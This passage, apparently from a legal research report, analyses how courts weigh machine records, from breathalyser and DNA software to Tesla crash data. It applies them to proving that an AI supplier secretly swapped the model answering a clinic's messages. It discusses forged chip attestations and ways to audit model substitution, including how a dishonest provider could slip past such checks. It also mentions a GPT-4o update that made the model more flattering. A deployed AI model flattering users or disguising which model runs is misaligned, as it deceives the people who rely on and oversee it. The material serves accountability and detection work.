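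Draeger then asked to join the case. The court saw considerable force in the argument that no one needs to explain how a machine works if it keeps giving correct answers, but it allowed the defendants to examine the code because of their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Chun* (2007), an interim order, made the defendants pay for the review and limited it to whether two versions of the software reliably analyzed, recorded and reported results. An independent software firm was to report within 90 days of receiving the code. The two sides could not agree on a firm, so each hired its own, and the firms reached different conclusions. King heard ten more days of testimony.

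The review found one error that could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, with infrared light and with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol, so two breaths give four readings. If those readings differ too much, the driver blows a third time and the machine has six. The programmer had reserved memory for only four readings in the step that calculates the final result, and the overflow altered the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the machine skipped it and reported the next lowest, which overstated the driver's alcohol level. Early experience suggested that up to 5 percent of drivers might need a third breath.

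Each report printed all six readings correctly, so instead of excluding the affected tests, the court ordered the State to recalculate them with a corrective formula. This would have been impossible if the machine had stored only its final answer. A supplier that keeps the signed measurements as well as the verifier's verdict gives a court the same option.

Other discoveries mattered less to the outcome. The software raised some fuel-cell readings to correct for aging cells, which undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the machine used two independent measurements. Neither software firm recognized this feature in the code, and the court learned of it from Draeger's own programmer. The court accepted the adjustment because it was small and had scientific support. Draeger had also switched off a function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court ordered it restored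 but found no credible evidence that its absence had produced a false report. A defense expert counted thousands of programming errors, but the court dismissed most of his criticism as a matter of style or theory.

The court admitted the Alcotest's results subject to conditions, including these:

- Only Draeger may change the software, and every printed report must identify the version in use.
- The State must give the public and the state bar detailed notice of any revision.
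- Draeger must offer defense lawyers and their experts training at a reasonable price.
- The State must recalibrate the machines every six months, where it had done so once a year.
- Prosecutors must hand over twelve documents about the machine's testing and calibration, and the operator must be available to testify.

Getting the software changed was harder. In 2013 lawyers for 20 people charged with drunk driving argued that the State had not made the revisions or built a proper database of test results. The court rejected the challenge, ruling that the test was reliable and that the database complied with its order, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

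### The trade-secret argument over DNA software

The next major dispute in New Jersey concerned software that no court in the state had yet approved. It reached the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program handles small or mixed samples. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit the suspect as a contributor with how well they fit an unrelated person. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items.

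Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, at a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. Perlin's case against disclosure had several parts:

- The code gave Cybergenetics an advantage in a market where at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a leak would destroy its value.
- More than thirty validation studies and publications had already tested the program's results.
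- The code ran to about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.
- Pickett's expert could test the program online or inspect the code on the company's terms.

Those terms required supervision and video recording throughout, allowed only handwritten notes, and set an automatic fine of $1 million for a breach. Nathaniel Adams, the defense expert, objected that he needed to run the code, document his inspection and consult specialists in other fields. The defense offered its own confidentiality order, which barred anyone with an interest in competing software from seeing the code.

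The defense and its supporters also argued that validation was not enough. Validation shows that a program gave good answers on the samples in the study, but software can fail abruptly on other inputs, and a correct method can be coded wrongly. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the other. Upturn, a technology-policy group that filed a brief, pointed out that every study predated the version used on Pickett's samples.

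New Jersey's Attorney General argued that the legal standard required general acceptance, not infallibility, and that other courts had admitted TrueAllele without a review of the code. Eighteen courts had refused such a review. The judges replied that those courts had relied largely on Perlin's own testimony and studies. The judges ordered access to the code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it.

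The judges cited problems in two similar programs. A review of the code behind New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool found an undocumented step that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation. The judges also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but acknowledged that testing had found those errors before anybody read the code. STRmix (2021) complained that several of the briefs contained incorrect information about its product. The New York program is therefore better evidence that reading the code can reveal what testing misses.

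Disclosure was not automatic. The owner must first show that the material is a trade secret, and the burden then moves to the defendant to show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers:

- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- which safeguards can protect the owner's property
- anything else that is particular to the case

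Adams had met this test with a 24-page declaration explaining which materials he needed and why. In an earlier New Jersey case, *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the same court had set aside an order to produce the algorithms of a bullet-imaging device, because nothing concrete in the record supported the request.

A protective order also needs serious penalties to reassure the owner. Criminal Legal News reports that the *Pickett* court listed license suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt as penalties. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors still asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information and overlooked important evidence.

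### Getting inside a chip whose maker is not in the case

The patient's lawyer can challenge the supplier's own program more easily than the chip. That program read the model file, computed its hash and passed the message to the model. The supplier is a party and can produce the program's code, and an expert can give a specific reason for needing it, which is to confirm that the program loaded the same file it hashed. A judge could protect the supplier's trade secrets with the kind of order used in *Pickett*.

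The chip's firmware belongs to its maker, a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel that is not a party to the dispute. In a US federal case, the patient's lawyer can subpoena the maker. If the maker objects that the firmware is a trade secret, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to cancel the subpoena. To prevent that, the patient would have to show a substantial need that she cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship, and ensure that the maker is reasonably compensated. An English court can order someone outside the case to disclose documents if they are likely to support the applicant's case or damage an opponent's, and if disclosure is necessary to decide the claim fairly or to save costs.

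*Pickett* and *Chun* would give the patient only limited help, because both courts emphasized the rights of people accused of crimes and she is suing for money. In *Pickett*, the software's owner was also the State's expert witness. Draeger, in *Chun*, is a closer parallel to a chip maker, since it had sold the machines to the State and at first stayed out of the case. But the Alcotest was the main evidence against many drivers, so Draeger had a strong commercial reason to defend it, while a chip maker might not care about one injury claim.

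An assertion that all software contains errors would probably fail, as the request in *Ghigliotty* did. The patient would have a better chance if her expert found something specific, for example:

- The server was running a firmware version with a known security flaw that could affect attestation.
- Two competent verifiers disagreed about the same signed file for reasons that the maker's published documents did not explain.
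- An identical chip reported the same measurement after the expert had changed the software that it was supposed to measure.

The expert could run the last of these tests without source code. If the chip passed, the supplier would argue that the test had met the patient's need without the code, and many judges would agree. The best answer to that argument is the Alcotest's overflow, which occurred only after a third breath and which ordinary tests could easily miss. The expert should also test unusual conditions, such as a restart, a failed update or a switch between models.

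It is unclear who should bear the consequences if the maker refuses to cooperate. King was willing to draw an inference against the Alcotest even though the State did not control Draeger's code. The clinic's supplier would say that it cannot force Nvidia to disclose anything, and the patient would answer that the supplier chose to rely on Nvidia's chip. A judge might avoid the question by accepting testimony from one of the maker's engineers, or by asking an independent expert to examine the firmware in confidence. Both software firms missed the fuel-cell adjustment, which suggests that the engineer's testimony could be as useful as the code.

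The patient may not be able to afford any of this. In *Job*, a dispute over £2,100, the order included £15,000 for the bank's legal costs before trial. The New Jersey drivers also had to pay for their review, but there were twenty of them and the result governed cases across the state. Many courts could also use a single review of a widely used chip. The Alcotest did not originally print its software version, but the chip's signed measurements identify the firmware, so a later court could tell whether the clinic's server had the reviewed version that night.

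## How much weight the record deserves: forgery, error and independent checks

Suppose the judge admits the supplier's record, which reads "model A", and the patient's expert gets all the access she asked for. The jury still has to decide how far to believe the record. It could mislead them because somebody forged it, it contains an honest mistake, or it leaves out something that would change its meaning. The patient's lawyer needs to know which to suspect, because signs of forgery are mostly in the hardware, while an honest mistake is more likely to be in a settings file or the reference list.

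### Forged records

In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. In 2026, another team showed it could forge attestations from one older family of AMD processors, as *AMD SEV-SNP* notes. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a statement about software that never ran, and the signature will trace back to the maker's root key as a genuine one would. The 2025 attack also affects Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the main processor's protected environment, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

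The 2025 researchers needed physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD both based their replies on that. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, still treats physical attacks of this type as "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. AMD called this one out of scope too, but released fixes in December 2025 anyway. Newer chips have had flaws as well. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one in some Zen 5 processors that a person with administrator rights could use to undermine the protected environment. The patient's expert should therefore check the firmware version in the attestation against the maker's security notices, whatever the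 age of the chip.

The makers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a server worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own hardware to deceive one customer. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects against the company that runs the server's software but depends on the honesty of whoever physically holds the machine, although these are usually the same company.

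In the clinic's case, that trust goes to the supplier, which is the defendant. It can open the server whenever it likes, and a record showing "model A" could save it from paying damages. If the supplier instead rents its servers from a large cloud company, a physical attack would need help from someone there who has no stake in the lawsuit. The patient's lawyer should find out who holds the hardware before paying for an expert on forgery.

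Timing also limits forgery. If the clinic chose the nonce and received the signed receipt with the answer, the supplier would have had to forge the record that night, before anyone complained. A supplier that was secretly sending thousands of requests to a cheaper model might do that, but one that wanted to hide a single error could not, because it would not yet have known about the error.

A maker can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. In 2025, researchers built a program that issued false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to fetch a version dated after November 9. It warned that a sample verification tool with an older list built in would keep accepting the false attestations.

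A verifier's report that reads "passed" should therefore give the date of the revocation list used, and the expert should repeat the check with the current list. If the key has since been revoked, the clinic's record could still be true, because the key may have signed honest statements before anyone extracted it.

### Mistaken records

Honest mistakes may well produce more wrong records than forgery does, although nobody seems to have counted. In one example NVIDIA has published, the company permanently switches off faulty memory channels to keep some of its Hopper GPUs in service. This changes the GPUs' measurements, so older drivers reported a mismatch on genuine, working GPUs. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and said the failures were not a security vulnerability. A juror who saw only "measurement mismatch" might reasonably have suspected tampering.

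Other mistakes could hide a switch of models. If someone entered model B's fingerprint in the reference list under the name "model A", every signature would still be valid. A wrong clock could also hide the switch. If the supplier switched to model B at midnight and its server's clock was an hour slow, a message that model B sorted at 12:30 would carry the time 11:30, before the switch.

A model's name can also come to refer to something different. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers routinely change the weights, system prompt or safety filters behind a model's public name without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

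OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to its responses to help identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and found that none of the names kept one stable configuration, not even those that include a date to mark a fixed version. They attribute most such changes to ordinary maintenance. The clinic might therefore have tested one "model A" in March and received another in June without anybody lying. If the clinic had asked for a hash of the weights on the day of the test, it could have been used to check whether the model was the same.

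### Incomplete records

A genuine, accurate record can still mislead by omission, as when the supplier runs two models and offers only the receipt from one. The supplier can also prevent a record from existing. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that whoever controls the server can stop the protected software from requesting an attestation, or refuse to pass it on.

The patient's lawyer should therefore compare the number of receipts with the number of messages the clinic sent that night. If the clinic sent 212 messages and the supplier produces 180 receipts, all for model A, the jury needs an explanation for the 32 messages without receipts, especially if the patient's message is among them.

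### An example with numbers

The invented figures below show how these risks affect the record's weight. Nobody has measured the real rates for attested AI services.

| What the supplier produces | Probability if model A ran | Probability if model B ran |
|---|---|---|
| A record reading "A" | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| A record reading "B" | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| No usable record | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Suppose the jurors think the two models equally likely before they see the record. A record reading "A" is 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9 times as probable if model A ran as it is if model B ran. This figure is the likelihood ratio, written Λ. If P(A) is the probability of model A before the record, the probability afterwards is

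P(A | record) = Λ × P(A) / (Λ × P(A) + 1 − P(A))

With P(A) at 0.5, the probability of model A is about 83 percent. The 0.20 affects this result far more than the 0.98 does. If the supplier reduced the chance of a false "A" from 0.20 to 0.01, the likelihood ratio would rise to 98 and the probability of model A to about 99 percent.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) applies the same formula to tests that detect AI-generated media. A detector that catches 99 percent of AI-generated items and wrongly flags 1 percent of other items has a ratio of 99. The paper proposes that American courts admit evidence from such tests only if the ratio is at least 10. A record with a ratio of 4.9 would fall below that threshold, although it could easily meet Rule 901's low standard for authentication.

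Suppose that, of the 0.20, 0.12 comes from outdated labels and errors in the reference list, 0.05 from genuine receipts for model A when the clinic received model B's answer, and 0.03 from forgery. Hardware that nobody could break would remove only the 0.03, raising the probability from 83 to 85 percent. Eliminating the outdated labels and reference list errors instead would raise it from 83 to 92 percent. Forgery would account for much more of the total if the supplier had a strong motive to cheat and its own machine room.

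A record reading "B" is much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.005 = 156 in favor of model B, which makes model B about 99 percent likely. The supplier has no reason to forge a record that hurts its own case, so a false "B" would mainly come from a mistake. Even if such mistakes were ten times as common, model B would still be about 94 percent likely.

With these figures, a missing record is weak evidence, because it raises the probability of model B only to 57 percent. That could change if the supplier could no longer produce a false "A". If it then withheld the record whenever it would previously have produced a false one, the 0.19 would move to the bottom row, and a missing record would raise the probability of model B to about 93 percent.

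The jurors' conclusion also depends on what they believed before seeing the record. If the patient's lawyer finds an email ordering the switch and the jurors think there is a 90 percent chance that model B was used, the ordinary record reading "A" lowers that only to 65 percent. The improved record would lower it to 8 percent.

### Why courts resist the arithmetic

English judges have repeatedly rejected this way of reasoning. In *Regina v Adams*, a 1996 appeal in a rape case that rested on DNA evidence, the defense had taught the jury to use Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the formula above, to combine the evidence. The Court of Appeal held that jurors should use their "individual common sense and knowledge of the world", and that formulas distract them from doing so. A second jury heard a similar explanation and also convicted, and the court rejected the method even more firmly when it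 dismissed the second appeal.

The Court of Appeal took a similar view in a civil case about a fire at a recycling center, *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). The council had argued that a judge should give each possible cause a percentage and ask whether any exceeds 50. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound", according to HSF Kramer's *The burden of proof and competing theories on causation* (2013). He thought the judge should ask whether the case for believing in a suggested cause is stronger than the case for not believing in it. He also thought it wrong to say there is a 25 percent chance that something has already happened. A Cambridge statistician replied in Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* that he would have to tell his students the court had made the philosophy behind their course illegal.

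Doubts about where the numbers come from are harder to answer. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction partly because an expert on shoe marks had relied on uncertain figures for how common the shoes were (Slaw, *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder*, 2011). In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction after a prosecutor had invented probabilities for details such as a blonde ponytail and a partly yellow car, multiplied them and told the jury that the chance of an innocent match was one in 12 million.

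The clinic example has the same weakness, because its 0.20 is also invented. Real data on the starting point is scarce. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. But some of those services may only have compressed the model, and the figure covers a market rather than the clinic's supplier. An expert who gave the jury the 83 percent figure would deserve the criticism made in *R v T* and *Collins*.

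The arithmetic still helps lawyers and judges check their reasoning. It shows why it is useful to ask the supplier's engineer how often the system would produce this record if model B had run, and why the strength of the signature is only part of the answer. It also helps them avoid counting one piece of evidence twice. If the supplier's log and its signed receipt both take the name "model A" from one settings file, an error in that file would make both wrong, so the log adds almost nothing to the receipt.

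A third use is in cases with several competing explanations. In *Re A* (2018), the Court of Appeal described assigning probabilities to past events as pseudo-mathematics. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), one of them a High Court judge, responded by warning that a court risks serious injustice if it finds as fact something with a probability below one half.

Suppose the evidence shows a 40 percent chance that model A ran, a 35 percent chance that the system automatically fell back to model B and a 25 percent chance that someone deliberately switched to model B. Model A is the most likely single explanation, but there is a 60 percent chance that model B ran. The patient should win on that point without proving why model B ran. A judge who applied Toulson's test to the question "Did model B run?" would reach the same result, but a judge who compared the three explanations one by one might not.

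### Running the message again

A court does not have to rely on the record alone. If the supplier kept the patient's message, the system prompt and the settings, an expert can load weights that match model A's fingerprint, run the message again and compare the new answer with the original.

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different answers even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several customers' requests together, in groups whose size keeps changing. The order of addition on the GPU depends partly on the size of the group, and the tiny differences can build up until the model picks another word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues,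 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable word.

Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that allows for this. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally choose each one partly at random, using random numbers generated from a value called the seed. The expert gives a trusted copy of the model the message, the recorded answer and the same seed. At each position, the check measures how far the recorded token falls short of the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Honest runs matched on more than 98 percent of tokens, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

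The check almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a version compressed to four bits per weight within about 300 tokens. Smaller changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The check worked best when the expert used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, and an attestation would identify both.

The clinic's answer was a single word, which is too short for this method. Over 95 percent of tokens can match even when the provider has altered the model slightly, so a match on "routine" would be almost worthless. Repeated runs could give the jury better evidence. Suppose model A answers "routine" to the patient's message in 20 of 1,000 runs, and model B in 900. The answer the clinic received is then 45 times as probable from model B. If an ordinary record reads "A", which favors model A by a ratio of 4.9, the combined evidence makes model B about 90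 percent likely. If the improved record reads "A", the ratio is 98, and model A would still be more likely, at 69 percent.

To use this method, the expert needs the model's weights. The developer of a private model may refuse to release them, and rival states checking each other's systems would be even more reluctant. She also needs the seed if the answer involved random choices. Without it, she can measure how probable the answer was under model A, but this version needs five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

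For a short answer, a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations would also help, if the supplier had saved one. With these samples, Karvonen and colleagues could detect four-bit compression from two tokens. The samples show that model A processed the text but not that model A wrote it, because a supplier could get the answer from model B and then run it through model A. That would cost as much as using model A to write the answer, so it would not suit a supplier trying to save money. A supplier trying to escape liability could still do it after the complaint, so the clinic should receive the samples with the answer.

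### Testing the service from outside

When the supplier will not cooperate, an expert can send questions to its service and analyze the answers. This gives weaker guarantees than methods that need the supplier's participation, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). In one of the paper's tests, a simple text classifier detected four-bit compression perfectly in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but did little better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version. An error rate measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

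Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested 26 apparently honest services running two open models. For each answer, their method calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over the answer's tokens, s is how surprising each token is to the claimed model, H is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance. The method first adjusts the temperature to allow for the provider's own settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many, for example more than 7 in 200.

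In simulated audits of 200 questions, the method wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9 percent of the time. When another model answered 10 percent of the questions, the method detected the substitution in at least 69 percent of audits in 13 of 16 settings. It was least effective at detecting an earlier release of the same model. In one setting with longer answers, it detected that substitute in no more than 7 percent of audits, even when the substitute answered more than 10 percent of the questions.

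A clean result can therefore be weak evidence that no substitution took place. In the test that used short answers from Alibaba's Qwen model, the method caught the main substitute 33 percent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service at most 3.5 percent of the time. Starting from an even chance of substitution, an alarm would raise the probability to at least 90 percent, while a clean result would lower it only to 41 percent. An alarm may also have a cause other than substitution. One service that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

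These tests show how the service behaved on the day of the audit, but they cannot identify which model produced a particular past answer. An alarm soon after the patient's injury would support her claim that the supplier was switching models. Random audits agreed in advance could help estimate how often the supplier's records are wrong.

### Bills, network traffic and electricity

The supplier's bill to the clinic is weak evidence because, as Mei and colleagues point out, a dishonest supplier would charge for model A whichever model it used. Bills that other companies send to the supplier are more useful. If the supplier buys access to model A from its developer, the developer's invoices show how much the supplier used. Suppose the clinic was the supplier's only customer for model A and sent 6,000 messages in June, but the developer billed the supplier for only 1,500 requests. Most of the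 messages must have gone elsewhere. The developer has no obvious reason to understate its own sales, much as the telephone company in *Rahman* had no reason to invent a call.

Network records can show which machine received the clinic's message, when the reply left and roughly how large each was, even if both were encrypted. If the only server holding model A had no traffic at that moment, the receipt would be hard to believe. But traffic to that server would not show which model answered, since one machine can run several. The supplier would find it harder to alter a record from the clinic's internet provider or an outside cloud company than one from its own equipment.

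Electricity use is the least precise of these records. A much larger model generally needs more power for each answer, so a month of readings far below what model A requires would suggest a smaller one. But a one-word answer accounts for a tiny part of a server's consumption, particularly when the GPU is handling dozens of other requests. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published test of whether power or network records can identify the model behind a single answer. An expert who wanted to use them would first have to run both models on the supplier's type of server and measure how often the readings indicated the wrong model.

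## Using the record to prove liability for harm

Even if a jury finds that model B sorted the patient's message, the supplier could still win. How much the finding helps depends on who is suing. The clinic's contract required model A, so proof that model B was used comes close to proving a breach, but the clinic must then show the loss the breach caused. The patient has no contract with the supplier, so she would sue for negligence or for a defective product, and proving which model was used is not enough for either claim.

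Using a cheaper model is not careless if it sorts messages as well as the old one, and a model is not defective merely because it sometimes misses an emergency, since nurses miss some too. The patient's expert can use the record to find out which model to test. The record can also help the patient introduce other patients' cases as evidence. American courts generally admit earlier accidents as evidence of a defect only if they were substantially similar to the one on trial, and receipts with the same fingerprint would show that two bad answers came from the same weights.

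Causation is harder to prove. The repeated runs imagined earlier gave model A a 98 percent chance of flagging the message. But the flag would have helped only if somebody at the clinic had read the message that night, and only if earlier treatment would have prevented the harm. If the chances of those two conditions are 80 and 60 percent (both figures are invented), the chance that all three hold is 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 47 percent. A jury that weighed the three conditions together would find against the patient, while one that accepted each in turn would find for her. The record has no bearing on the last two conditions, which would have to be proved with evidence about the clinic's staffing and testimony from medical experts.

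Several parties might also share the blame: the supplier that switched models, the developer that trained model B, a cloud company whose gateway rerouted the message, and the clinic that left it unread until the afternoon. A receipt identifies a machine and its software, but the patient needs emails, change logs or testimony to show who chose model B.

### Crash recorders in American courts

For more than twenty years, people injured in car crashes have also had machine records that do not by themselves prove somebody was at fault. Most new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, a function of the airbag computer that saves a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking and seat-belt use.

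In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), an Illinois driver claimed that her airbag had gone off when it should not have, and the company used data from the car in its defense. The appeals court upheld the use of the data, reasoning that crash sensors had been in cars for over a decade and that recording and downloading their data was not a novel technique. A Florida appeals court followed that ruling in *Matos v. State* (2005), a prosecution over a crash that killed two teenage girls. The recorder in the defendant's car had logged a speed of 114 miles per hour in a 30-mile-per-hour zone.

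Regulation then made the data easier to use. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, specified what recorders must save and in what format. The rule applies to any car built from September 2012 that has a recorder. Carmakers must also make a tool for reading the data commercially available. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order to access it.

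An injured person's engineer can therefore buy the reader for a car's crash recorder, download the file and check it against skid marks and crushed metal. An attestation allows something similar for the chip, because the makers publish the format and anyone can run a verifier. No such standard covers the supplier's own program, which hashed the model and passed on the message, or the software behind a modern driver-assistance system. The recorder rules do not require carmakers to save what that software detected or decided, and sometimes only the maker can read the data.

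### What the Tesla recorded

Data of that kind was central to *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-shaped intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

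The parties agreed on much of what the car had done, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025):

- Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62.
- About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake. The car went on steering.
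- The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes.
- Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave no reason.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving.

Even with all this, the two sides disagreed about which functions were working at the end. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator had overridden the system. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the car had malfunctioned but could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The clinic's expert would have the same difficulty if the supplier's service combined model A with a filter or a fallback rule that could change the model's answer. The record could then correctly show that model A was running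 without explaining the result.

### The missing snapshot

Moments after a fatal crash, a Tesla bundled its camera and sensor data into a file the company calls a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in the Washington Post story *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted.

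The plaintiffs began asking for the snapshot in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers for the two identifiers it uses to index such files, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla told the court that it had already produced everything it had.

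In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla then proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs refused because starting it could trigger automatic updates that might damage the data. Their consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes of opening it, he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the data.

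He used the data to make a video of what the car had detected. It shows a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, or about 91 feet per second, those distances correspond to roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data would show that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

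In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed data on purpose, and the plaintiffs had everything they wanted three months before trial. But she found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate evidence it had held since the start of the lawsuit, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot.

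### The verdict and the appeal

The jury heard about the missing data anyway. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, testimony also indicated that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

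Both sides relied on the recovered video. Tesla's lawyer told the jurors that it helped the company because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had detected the danger and warned nobody.

The jury accepted both. It put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed its share of the compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all.

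Tesla then asked for a new trial, partly because of the evidence about its handling of the data. Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had offered this evidence only to obtain punitive damages. It said the judge had ruled the evidence irrelevant to those damages but still let the plaintiffs' lawyers tell the jury it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla reasoned that what a company did with its files after a crash cannot make the car's design more or less defective.

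Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

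Tesla's argument has some force. Losing a record is evidence about its contents only if the party had a reason to lose it, and Bloom had found no deliberate concealment. But jurors could reasonably distrust a company's account of its own system after learning that its earlier statements about the data were wrong. If the appeals court sides with Tesla, a patient whose supplier accidentally lost a receipt will find it harder to tell the jury about the loss.

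The Florida plaintiffs recovered the snapshot because the police had kept a computer that Tesla did not control. A cloud service leaves nothing at the scene, so the patient's only other copy would be whatever the clinic had saved.

### When a party loses data it should have kept

In the United States, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The clinic's supplier might reach that point when the clinic reports the injury, so the patient's lawyer should write to it at once and say exactly what to keep. To do that, the lawyer needs to know what records exist. For example, Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews the design of automotive software, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla "phones home" after a crash with data that includes whether Autopilot was on. In the clinic's case, the lawyer's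 list should include the attestations and receipts, the reference list as it stood that night, the gateway's routing log, the system prompt and settings, and the weights of both models.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs electronic data that a party has lost. It applies only if three things are true:

- The party should have preserved the data because it was in a lawsuit or expected one.
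- It lost the data because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nobody can restore the data or replace it from another source.

The remedy then depends on the party's state of mind. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", a phrase from the rule quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023). Such measures can include letting both sides present evidence about the loss. Ending the case or making an adverse inference, meaning permission or an instruction to assume that the lost data was unfavorable, requires a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data.

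Before 2015 some federal courts drew the inference from carelessness alone. Allman (2024), an essay on the intent requirement, defends the change as a guard against overreacting to negligence. It notes that most courts decide intent themselves, though some leave it to the jury.

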